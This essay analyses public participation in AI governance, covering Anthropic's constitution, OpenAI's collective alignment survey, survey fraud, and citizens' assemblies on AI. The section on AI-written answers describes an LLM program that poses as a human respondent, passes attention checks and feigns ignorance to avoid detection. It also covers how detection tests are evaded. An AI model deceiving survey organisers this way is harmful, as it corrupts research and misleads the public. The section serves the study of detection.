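In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document of more than 20,000 words that explains the values the company wants Claude to have. The document credits Anthropic colleagues, external reviewers and several Claude models. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts, but its account of the drafting mentions no survey, vote or other public process. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named external reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. In *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) objects that the document has no public mandate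 and leaves open whether outsiders who examine it will have any real power to change it.

Amanda Askell, the document's primary author, gave one reason for central drafting in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), a podcast interview. If many people each wrote the part they cared about, the model might end up with different values in different areas. The 2023 constitution gives this concern some support, since it had 75 separate rules and no way to choose between them. But this is an argument for a single editor, who could still start from what a representative group wanted. Askell also suggested creating something like case law, with examples of how Claude should handle difficult situations. Members of the public could judge such cases more easily than amend a long philosophical text.

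Publishing the constitution allows anyone to respond, and Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, gives public feedback as one reason to publish it. But the constitution takes well over an hour to read, and its authors say they put precision before accessibility. Respondents will therefore be self-selected, much as commenters on the AI Action Plan were, and will probably be an even narrower group because they have to read the constitution first.

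Anthropic has since consulted more widely, though not through a representative sample. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's talks with clergy, academics and others from over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and its promise to involve a broader range of people later. Anthropic's interviews with Claude users also give those users an indirect influence, but they exclude people who don't use Claude.

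## OpenAI's survey on model behaviour: what payment does and does not buy

The participants in Anthropic's experiment had to think up rules for a chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI gave about the same number of people the easier task of comparing finished answers. It wanted to find out where the public disagreed with its Model Spec, a published document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI had been running pilot studies of similar size, but said in February 2025 that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

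### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts, or messages a user might send to a chatbot. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking. They also scored some criteria for a good answer and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release of data from the same study, reproduces several of the prompts. In one, a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without getting sued.

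Neither account mentions payment, but people rarely do that much reading and writing for a company unpaid.

Participants had to read English, though they could write their explanations in their own language. OpenAI acknowledges that this requirement and other criteria, which it does not list, introduced selection bias. In Japan or Chile, people who read English easily probably have more education and use AI more than other people there. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of 16 percentage points.

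### From rankings to changes in the Spec

Participants never saw the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the Spec to one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had the model rank the same four answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

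If the 80% counts pairs of answers, as the CoVal analysis does, two unrelated rankings would agree half the time, so participants who clicked at random would have lowered the figure. If a tenth of participants did so, the rest agreed with the ranker about 83% of the time. Other features of the design may have raised the figure. OpenAI notes that it had previously trained the ranker on human preference data, so the ranker may interpret vague passages of the Spec in whatever way people tend to like. The figure also depends on the four answers, which OpenAI generated, because people easily agree on which answer is better when one is good and the other is terrible.

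OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether the participants would have recognised them as their own.

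OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, one adopted change clarified that the model may produce political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a specific politician or party. LLMBase, a news site, reports that many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular groups, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred pending more research and product work.

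The chance that OpenAI would act on the input (q in the calculus of voting) varied with the subject. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of priority. Participants therefore had the most influence over wording and the least over the company's firmest limits.

### The criteria people wrote

CoVal contains better evidence of how carefully people worked. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants saw six ready-made criteria, such as "present arguments for and against", and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria.

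Hitzig and colleagues used language models to filter out entries that ignored the instructions, such as "Yes", "+1" and "I like this". They also filtered out criteria that were irrelevant, unclear, too subjective or self-contradictory, such as one that told the model both to be neutral and to take a side. They don't report how many entries they removed, so the share of careless entries is unknown.

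About 15,000 criteria survived for 986 prompts, or 15.4 per prompt, and an average of 16.7 people worked on each prompt. If six of the 15.4 were the ready-made ones, participants wrote about nine usable criteria per prompt, or 56 for every 100 times someone worked on a prompt. By the same averages, a typical participant completed about 16 prompts, when five would have been enough. Many people therefore did more than they were paid to do, unless OpenAI paid by the prompt or offered a bonus for writing criteria.

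A written criterion could also carry a surprising amount of weight, because only its author rated it. In the full dataset, each criterion an answer satisfies adds

average rating × (number of raters)^¼

to the answer's score, before an adjustment that puts all prompts on the same scale. A ready-made criterion that 17 people rate at 5 on average adds about 10. One that a single participant writes and rates at 10 also adds 10. As in Anthropic's experiment, people who take the trouble to write have far more influence than people who only choose between options.

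The short version, CoVal-core, partly reverses this. It merges similar criteria and keeps up to four per prompt, choosing the highest-rated ones that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted the answer to explain the relevant Islamic context, while another criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version includes a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but not the Islamic context, so anyone who used only that version would not know that a participant had wanted it.

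To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with new answers to 140 of the prompts. Of the original participants, 685 returned, and 297 new people from 31 countries joined them. Each person ranked three answers per prompt. In both groups, people preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores agreed with the average ranking of everyone who judged a prompt on about 75% of pairs, a higher rate because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals.

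The result for the new group matters most, because about a third of the original participants didn't come back and those who did were probably the more interested ones. The scores also predicted the choices of the new participants, who had played no part in creating them, which would be unlikely if the original participants had clicked at random. It is less certain how much the original participants contributed to this result. They started from ready-made criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues report no comparison with criteria that a model had written alone. The new participants may also have resembled the original ones, since they had volunteered for the same kind of work.

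### What a fee changes

A fixed fee, F, makes people more willing to take part. The condition from the calculus of voting becomes

F + qpB − C + D > 0,

and a large enough F satisfies it even for someone with no interest in AI. But somebody who has already accepted receives F whether they think hard or not. The fee therefore drops out of the decision about how much effort to make, which depends on the tiny value of influencing the result and on whatever interest or obligation the person feels. The rational ignorance that Downs saw in voters is just as rational in a paid participant.

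A fixed fee can reward people for rushing. If a survey pays $20 and takes 100 minutes to do carefully or 30 minutes to click through, a careful participant earns $12 an hour and a careless one earns $40. Doubling the fee would attract more people, but they would still save 70 minutes by clicking through.

The fee affects effort only if careless people risk losing it. Suppose the organiser detects careless participants with probability k and refuses to pay them the fee, F. Care is then worthwhile when kF exceeds the value of the time that carelessness would save. For someone who values their time at $12 an hour, saving 70 minutes is worth $14. The organiser would have to catch more than 70% of careless participants with a $20 fee, but only 35% with a $40 fee. A higher fee therefore makes the same detection rate a stronger incentive. Even then, participants have reason to give only enough attention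 to pass the checks.

### What short tasks change

The other approach is to make a considered answer easier to give. To comment on the Model Spec directly, a participant would have to read a long document, imagine how each rule would apply in practice, and work out which rules take priority, whereas ranking four answers only requires reading what is on the screen. Someone who has never heard of the Spec can still tell that a reply to a worried parent sounds cold. If a considered judgement takes three minutes instead of three hours, curiosity or conscientiousness may be enough motivation to give one.

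This works for questions about what people like. It helps less with questions of fact, since few participants could have known whether an answer about polygyny in rural Senegal was accurate. It also doesn't help people judge what would happen if a model gave the same kind of answer to millions of users.

Short tasks also let the sponsor set the agenda. OpenAI chose which parts of the Spec to cover, picking principles on which it thought people could reasonably differ, and then generated the prompts, answers and ready-made criteria. Participants could add a criterion but not a prompt. Someone who thought chatbots shouldn't discuss suicide with teenagers at all could say so only if a relevant prompt came up. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, participants were able to put disability on the agenda.

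The design also gave OpenAI a reason to overrule the answers. OpenAI explains that participants judged each case separately, without weighing erotica against children's safety, for example, or considering mass political persuasion. It refused tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A company shouldn't ignore such serious concerns because a survey left them out. But unless a sponsor shows participants the main argument against an option, it learns little about whether that argument would change their minds. OpenAI could have shown some participants a paragraph on the risks and compared their rankings with everyone else's.

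### Screening out careless answers

The argument about fees also depends on detecting insincere respondents, and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has tested how well detection works. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults recruited from an online marketplace where people sign up to answer surveys for small rewards. Some of them were "bogus respondents", Mercer's term for people who make no effort to answer truthfully and simply try to finish.

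Mercer compared three ways of removing them. The first used trap questions whose true answer is almost certainly no. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist. The second used a commercial screening service that checks people's answers and devices before a survey starts. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter file.

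| | No screening | Trap questions | Screening service | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of the option listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| Registered voters who said they voted | 84% | 87% | 87% | 85% |

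Trap questions and the screening service clearly removed many careless answers. Matching to the voter file made the sample worse, because it mostly removed genuine respondents who didn't want to give their address. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

But none of the methods made the election estimates more accurate. Trump won by about two points, while the unscreened survey showed a tie. Every method shifted the result toward Harris, further from the actual outcome. The survey's turnout estimate, which Mercer puts at roughly 77%, was already too high and rose further.

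According to Mercer, two errors had been cancelling out. Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, while bogus respondents disproportionately said they had voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study, respondents who said yes to nearly everything had favoured Biden when asked about 2020, so they may name whoever won. Careless people therefore don't always answer at random, and their answers can push a result in one direction instead of towards 50%. Removing the bogus respondents left a more attentive sample and exposed its participation bias.

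Screening may also change who is in the sample. The screening service's flag rate was 13 points higher for people with a high school education or less than for graduates. Some of the people flagged were surely bogus respondents, but Mercer cannot know how many genuine people each method removed. If careful but less educated respondents are more likely to fail, screening gives a sponsor a more attentive but less representative sample. Anthropic may have done the same when it admitted only people who already followed AI.

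Bogus respondents can also undermine quotas. Trap questions flagged self-described Hispanic respondents more often than white ones, by 22 points, and also flagged many who said they were under 30. Mercer attributes this to bogus respondents claiming to belong to these groups, perhaps because researchers are keen to recruit from them. An organiser who sets a quota for young people may therefore fill part of it with older people.

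### Answers written by AI

OpenAI's requirement to write reasons would have exposed many of Pew's bogus respondents, some of whom answered a question about politics with "Pizza". Written reasons are weaker evidence of thought now that a language model can produce them in seconds. Only 1% of the written answers in Pew's survey were obviously written by AI, but Pew collected them in 2024 and may have missed subtler cases.

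In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) describes a program that used a language model to answer surveys. The program gave the model an invented age, income, education and home state, along with a record of its earlier answers, and entered its answers at human speed, with typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Westwood also set tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN. The program declined 97.7% of them, usually by pretending not to know how.

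People can use the same tools for part of a survey. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a popular recruitment site, admitted using AI to answer open questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one of its own pilot studies tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as translating the question.

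Estimates of how many respondents are fully automated are lower and vary widely by recruitment site. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person. Several tests were useless because real people failed them. The five best flagged only 2.4% of these people but caught every commercial AI agent that had simple instructions. On seven recruitment sites, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These shares may include people who pasted in text from elsewhere, and the tests may miss people who only use AI to polish their answers.

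Researchers disagree about how alarming this is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. Rothschild's group includes a Prolific employee and a former Prolific adviser, though Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific gives the group's view some independent support. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in fraudulent survey-taking, in which many apparent bots are people with little English who want the money. Whether the fraudulent answers come from bots or people may not matter much to a sponsor, since it can't learn what the public thinks from either.

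Detection increasingly relies on how people enter an answer. In tests on three surveys, *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that software for recognising AI-written text easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against programs that imitated a whole respondent. Many of those programs could still be identified by patterns in their behaviour. The experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) also found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use. AI agents in those experiments often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people, so clear instructions and a direct question about AI use can help. Neither measure would have stopped Westwood's program, which was instructed to pass as human.

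At present, the cost of faking responses helps protect surveys. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that the tests never detected, but running it cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1. A longer survey that paid $20 might be worth faking, even if the agent cost several times as much to run. Higher pay makes people more willing to take part and more afraid of losing the money, but it also makes fraud more profitable.

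A low fee doesn't deter anyone who wants to change the result. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. Fifty-two respondents at $6.23 each would cost about $324, though the attacker would also need accounts on the panel and invitations to the survey. A company with a stake in a rule for AI systems might find that cheap. Someone who controls 52 answers can have a good chance of deciding the result, unlike an ordinary respondent.

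Fake answers may be especially misleading in surveys about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the detection tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed.

### Paying people to predict each other

Organisers cannot pay people directly for thinking about how a chatbot should behave, because nobody can mark an opinion the way they would mark a quiz answer. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) proposes paying for predictions instead. Before voting, people predict how the whole group will vote, and the organiser pays them according to how accurate their predictions are. They are not paid for their votes, which all count equally.

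The scheme works because people's considered views are often related. Suppose a proposed rule is equally likely to be one that 80% of people would support after studying it or one that only 20% would. Someone who hasn't studied it should predict 50%, and will be wrong by 30 points. Someone who studies it and likes it has learned that other people probably will too, and should predict 68%. If everyone else has studied the rule, studying it reduces a person's average squared error from 0.09 to 0.058.

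If the organiser pays S × (1 − error²), with the error expressed as a fraction, people expect to earn most by stating their honest prediction. Studying the rule raises the expected payment by 0.032 × S, so S would have to be about $310 to cover $10 of effort. People who hadn't studied it would also receive most of that money. The organiser can subtract the same amount from every payment without weakening the incentive, but too large a deduction would leave people who guessed badly owing money.

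If people's considered views are unrelated to each other, the bet gives them no reason to study, but their mistakes are also unrelated and tend to cancel out in the average. Camara and colleagues show that, with large enough payments and groups, there is always an equilibrium in which people learn enough for their mistakes to cancel out. Bets therefore deal with shared mistakes, which averaging alone could not remove from the Moral Machine's results.

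The mechanism could be used where no answer is objectively correct, because it requires only a vote that the organiser can count and people who can work out their own view with some effort. Camara and colleagues' running example is a question of taste: how much will consumers value GPT-5 once they know it well? OpenAI is the organiser that wants the answer.

The main weakness is that a bet rewards agreement with the group, even if the group has not studied the rule. If nobody else studies it, the vote will reflect first impressions, and the best way for a participant to predict the vote is to consult their own. Everyone can then remain uninformed, because no one gains by being the only one to study the rule. Camara and colleagues prove that, in a large group, even this outcome is no worse than an organiser could achieve by relying on what people believed at the start. Ordinary majority voting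 can do worse than that. In one of their examples, a little free initial information eliminates the uninformed outcome, which suggests giving participants a short briefing before they bet.

The theory also sets no limit on payments. It assumes very large groups whose members start with the same beliefs, whereas about 17 people judged each of OpenAI's prompts. Its guarantee holds for the average value people place on something but fails for some other quantities, such as the share of people whose support exceeds a given level. Nobody had tested the mechanism on real participants when Camara and colleagues published it. A participant might also ask a chatbot to forecast the vote, and a good forecast would earn as much as studying the question.

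Camara and colleagues suggest using the scheme in a committee or citizens' assembly of randomly chosen people. A government that consulted a few hundred people instead of holding a vote of the whole electorate could spend some of the savings on rewarding accurate predictions.

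## The Snohomish County assembly on AI: invitation by lottery

In May and June 2026, residents of Snohomish County, just north of Seattle, spent three weekends advising their county government on how to use AI. The organisers sent invitations to random addresses, drew members by lottery from those who accepted, and paid them for their time. Unlike OpenAI's participants, who had only judged finished answers, the members questioned experts, argued with each other and wrote their own proposals. The assembly was therefore an attempt to reduce both participation bias and rational ignorance.

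### Why the county convened it

Snohomish County has more than 870,000 residents. Two members of its council, Republican Nate Nehring and Democrat Jared Mead, have worked together since 2021 to bridge the partisan divide. According to *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper The Herald, this work led a university centre to recommend them to Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League that was looking for places to hold civic assemblies.

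The organisers say press reports prompted the choice of subject. Two public broadcasters had found city officials in Everett and Bellingham using ChatGPT to write speeches, policy documents and replies to residents. OPB's *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025) notes that Washington's IT department had issued guidelines for state employees in 2023, but many local governments had no firm policy. But the Herald places the council's 3–1 vote for an assembly on AI in July 2025, and the reports appeared in late August, so they may have confirmed the choice more than they prompted it.

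### From 15,000 letters to 29 voters

Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to recruit assembly members, using the voter file and tax records. A renter who isn't registered to vote may be on neither list, so it also delivered about 250 invitations by hand to social service organisations and care providers. It then drew a group from those who responded, meant to match the county by age, gender, race or ethnicity, and geography. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* adds that software called Panel made the draw.

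| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Invited | about 15,250 letters |
| Volunteered | no published figure |
| Selected | 40 |
| Came on the first day | 32 |
| Took part in the final recommendations | 29 |

Some accounts give 40 members and others 29 because eight of the 40 never arrived and three left later, a loss of more than a quarter. The organisers' page nevertheless reports that 40 residents began work in May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of an event held in November, also gives 40 as the number who deliberated.

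The organisers have not published a breakdown of the 29 who remained, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dropouts changed the group's make-up. They could easily have changed it. For example, if people under 35 held 12 of the 40 seats and six of the 11 dropouts were under 35, the share of under-35s would have fallen from 30% to 21%.

Members received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, less than Washington's minimum wage. The organisers also provided childcare, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*. This is far more help than people get for attending a public hearing, but someone who works weekend shifts would still have lost money by taking part.

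### Three weekends of work

The assembly began with talks on AI from specialists in technology, law and government. The speakers over the three weekends included a law professor, a city council member who also works for Dell, a former prime minister of Norway who happened to be in town, and one of the journalists whose reports had drawn attention to the subject. Members also reviewed a list of AI tools that the county already used, including licence plate cameras and a program that suggests questions for 911 operators to ask. Some were annoyed to learn that the county was already using so much AI without having consulted anyone.

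No county employee spoke to the assembly. Nehring had recommended sending IT staff, but the county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected that they couldn't question the people they were writing rules for.

On the second weekend, members acted out scenes such as a heart attack victim calling an AI operator that was slow to understand. They then drafted proposals, pinned them to the walls and commented on each other's with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others thought the threshold should be 5%.

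On the last weekend, assembly members voted anonymously on their phones, with the running count on a big screen. A proposal needed 80% support to become a formal recommendation. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Those with between 50% and 80% support went into the final report as having "broad support".

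The assembly agreed unanimously on just one recommendation, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. It also recommended that humans make all final decisions, that staff be required to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and that people have legal recourse if the county leaks their data. The assembly also asked for an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

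A proposal that AI should help employees but not replace a whole department or type of job got 79%. If all 29 people voted, that is 23 votes, one short of passing. With all 40 members voting, it would have needed 32, so it would have passed if nine of the 11 missing people had supported it. Their absence may have changed at least this result.

The question the organisers chose also limited what members could recommend. Jessica Rhodes, who joined because she was "very against AI", complained to KNKX that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, the head of Civic Genius, replied that they had to focus on the question the council had asked and on matters the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix.

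The county did have some control over data centres, however. Later in June the council paused their development for at least six months, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*. There is no evidence that the assembly influenced this decision, which came about two weeks before members presented their report.

### The council's response

The council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the recommendations, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article from Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy. The Herald expected the response to explain which proposals the council would adopt and why. The council's agreement is a stronger commitment than the White House gave people who commented on the AI Action Plan, but it doesn't oblige the council to adopt anything.

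Members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and the council formally recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Mead had already told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation but that filing them away would be a disappointment. The council does not appear to have adopted any of them by early December.

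The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names FIDE North America, an organisation that specialises in citizens' assemblies, as the assembly's evaluator. FIDE also advised on the design, so it would partly be judging its own advice, and it does not appear to have published its findings. Much of the praise for the assembly comes from people involved in the project. For example, Civic Marketplace sponsored Barrett and Greene's article, which quotes at length the sponsor's chief executive, who also spoke at the assembly.

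### Why members of a small group might study the question

The political scientist James Fishkin accepts Downs's reasoning about mass elections but argues that a small assembly changes the incentives. One person's voice may matter in a group of a few dozen or a few hundred, and the organisers supply the time and the information. On this basis, Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample answers a survey, discusses the subject with the help of briefing materials and experts, and then answers again.

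In Snohomish County, the 80% rule meant that a member's chance of casting the deciding vote depended on how likely the others were to support the proposal. One person's vote decided the outcome only if exactly 23 of the other 28 members were in favor. If each of them had an 80% chance of supporting the proposal, this would happen 19% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, it would happen about once in 2,700 votes. Members had more influence during drafting, since one good objection could change a proposal before anyone voted.

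The other half of Fishkin's argument, about time and information, is probably more important. Even a decisive vote might have achieved nothing, because the council might not have acted. But once members had given up their weekends, listening to a speaker took little more effort than ignoring one. Unlike a paid survey participant, an assembly member can't finish sooner by being careless, and others at the table will notice if they haven't followed the discussion.

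Some members can still remain rationally ignorant. A member who finds the technical material dull can leave it to a software engineer in the group. Christiano would see nothing wrong with that, since people rely on others' knowledge all the time, but it gives the best-informed members extra influence. Organisers also gain influence because they choose the speakers. Their influence matters more for AI than for a subject on which the political parties have clear positions, because members have fewer ideas of their own to weigh against what they hear.

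Some members reported changing their minds. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all and came to see its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI every day, began to give more weight to its social effects. Reporters chose which members to quote, and these two might have changed their views that spring anyway, since AI was constantly in the news.

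A comparison group can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an exercise of this kind from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. The lab compared their answers with those of control groups. Suppose support for a rule rose from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% among similar people who didn't take part. The best estimate of the effect of the discussion would then be seven points, not twelve. Snohomish County seems to have had no comparison group, so it can't provide an estimate like this. (Nor would one show that the new opinions were better, only that the discussion had changed them.)

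### Whom 29 people can represent

Most people decline such invitations, and many of those who took part in Snohomish County arrived with strong views for or against AI, according to KNKX. The model of costly meetings would predict this, because taking part required 40 hours.

Suppose a fifth of residents feel strongly about AI, and 9% of them volunteer, compared with 1.5% of everyone else. Then 3% of the people invited would volunteer, and 60% of the volunteers would have strong feelings. A typical assembly of 40 would include 24 such people instead of eight, even if it matched the county by age, gender, ethnicity and geography. Organisers can reduce the problem by also asking volunteers about their attitude to AI and selecting a group whose attitudes match those in a survey of the public. None of the published accounts mentions such a question.

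Even without self-selection, the assembly would be too small to measure opinion precisely. A random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and a sample of 29 has one of about 18. Matching the group to the county on traits such as age reduces the margin a little, to the extent that those traits are related to opinions.

The 80% rule gives some protection against luck. If the public would split evenly on a proposal after attending the same sessions, fewer than one in 3,000 random groups of 29 would give it the 24 votes it needed. The rule is much less reliable at passing popular proposals. One that 70% of the public would support after the same sessions would pass only 9% of the time, and one with 80% support would pass 46% of the time. These figures assume that the votes are independent, but 29 people who have spent three weekends together influence each other.

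For the same reason, agreement within the assembly is weak evidence of agreement outside it. Youngblood told Barrett and Greene that different groups had come up with similar ideas, which suggested that the ideas would have broad appeal. But all the groups came from the same pool of volunteers and heard the same speakers, and the facilitators moved people between tables. It would be stronger evidence if two separate assemblies reached the same conclusions.

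Defenders of assemblies reply that assemblies are meant to produce considered reasons, not to measure opinion. Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge a proposal. The Snohomish members asked what happens to residents' data when another company buys the county's AI supplier. That is a good question however many people ask it, and a council can judge it on its merits.

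This reply is sound about the reasons, but it doesn't justify treating the votes as evidence of what the county thinks. Youngblood goes further than the reply justifies when she calls the recommendations a good representative look at how people feel about AI. After 40 hours of study, the members may also have become less like their neighbours. Mead thinks they probably know more about AI than the council does. If the council wants to know how much support the recommendations have, it could survey a larger random sample of residents, giving them the assembly's main arguments on each side.

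### Taiwan and Utah

Taiwan tried a larger and quicker version in 2024. Its digital ministry texted about 200,000 random phone numbers, asking for views on AI and the reliability of online information. About 450 people then discussed the subject online in small groups. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about five points, so chance was much less likely to skew the results than in Snohomish County. Self-selection was at least as serious a problem, however, since only about one person took part for every 440 messages sent. Later that year, Taiwan passed a law requiring online platforms to verify advertisers' identities, an anti-fraud measure that participants had discussed.

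In Utah, a coalition of non-partisan non-profits is running a pilot project that brings residents together to discuss AI in places such as a public library (The Daily Universe, *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making*). The organisers hope to turn it into a permanent link between residents and elected officials. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, groups the Utah panels with the Snohomish assembly as ways to bring the public into AI policy. The Snohomish members had one clear advantage over the Utah participants because a council had promised to answer them.

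### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Eleven days later, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and former Taiwanese digital minister Audrey Tang argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that agreement among executives was not enough, and proposed a global citizens' assembly.

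Their argument rests on a game called the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and hunters chase hares only when they fear that the others will. Landemore and Tang think that AI companies are in this position, and that the American and Chinese governments are too. All would be better off if everyone slowed down, but nobody wants to slow down alone.

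To illustrate how much trust this requires, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each side, racing is worth 6 whatever the other side does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each side then does better by slowing down if it is more than 60% sure that the other will too. Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Outside evaluators could check whether companies were keeping to the agreed pace, but evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, won't reassure a rival. The players also need a witness they all believe, and Landemore and Tang have that role in mind for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments.

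The argument fails if a player would rather win the race than share a slowdown. If racing while the other side slows down is worth 12 instead of 6, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, and no witness can change that. President Trump seems to see the race this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the administration still rejected a slowdown. It seems unlikely to give more weight to an assembly of 100 people, about four of whom would be American if seats followed population.

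*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies can decide how much risk a society should accept and review whether institutions behaved properly, but can't diagnose a technical incident or manage an emergency. By this reasoning, a global assembly couldn't detect a company secretly training a more powerful model, but it could set the risk thresholds that evaluators apply. That would answer Landemore and Tang's complaint that companies set their own thresholds.

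Time is another difficulty, since Snohomish County took a year to go from the council's vote to a report from 29 people. A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had conceded that there might be too little time for a full global process. She suggested starting with a consultation through AI companies' existing chatbots, followed by online discussions between people, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global one, with the United Nations as the natural convener. The result would have no legal force, but governments and companies that ignored it would damage their reputations.

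The first stage of this plan would repeat the main weakness of Anthropic's interviews, because it would leave out everyone who doesn't use a chatbot. Landemore accepts that the participants might be unrepresentative and that the models might distort their views when summarising them, and relies on the slower stages to correct both problems. The role of the United Nations is also hard to reconcile with the later demand for independence from national governments, since its members are governments. The UN has already set up a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue on AI, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, but neither is a citizens' assembly.

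Moving fast also carries a risk, which *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* illustrates with the example of a climate assembly held in the early 1970s. Its members might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait, and governments could have cited that conclusion for decades. A global assembly on AI could do similar damage if it met before its members had good evidence about the dangers. Organisers could reduce this risk by scheduling a second assembly in advance, but they would then have to pay for two.

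## How a selection lottery corrects for who volunteers

Most citizens' assemblies choose their members in two stages, as Snohomish County's did: random invitations, then a lottery among those who accept, who form the volunteer pool. The lottery has to respect quotas, which fix how many members must have a given trait. (The general name for choosing a body by lottery is sortition.)

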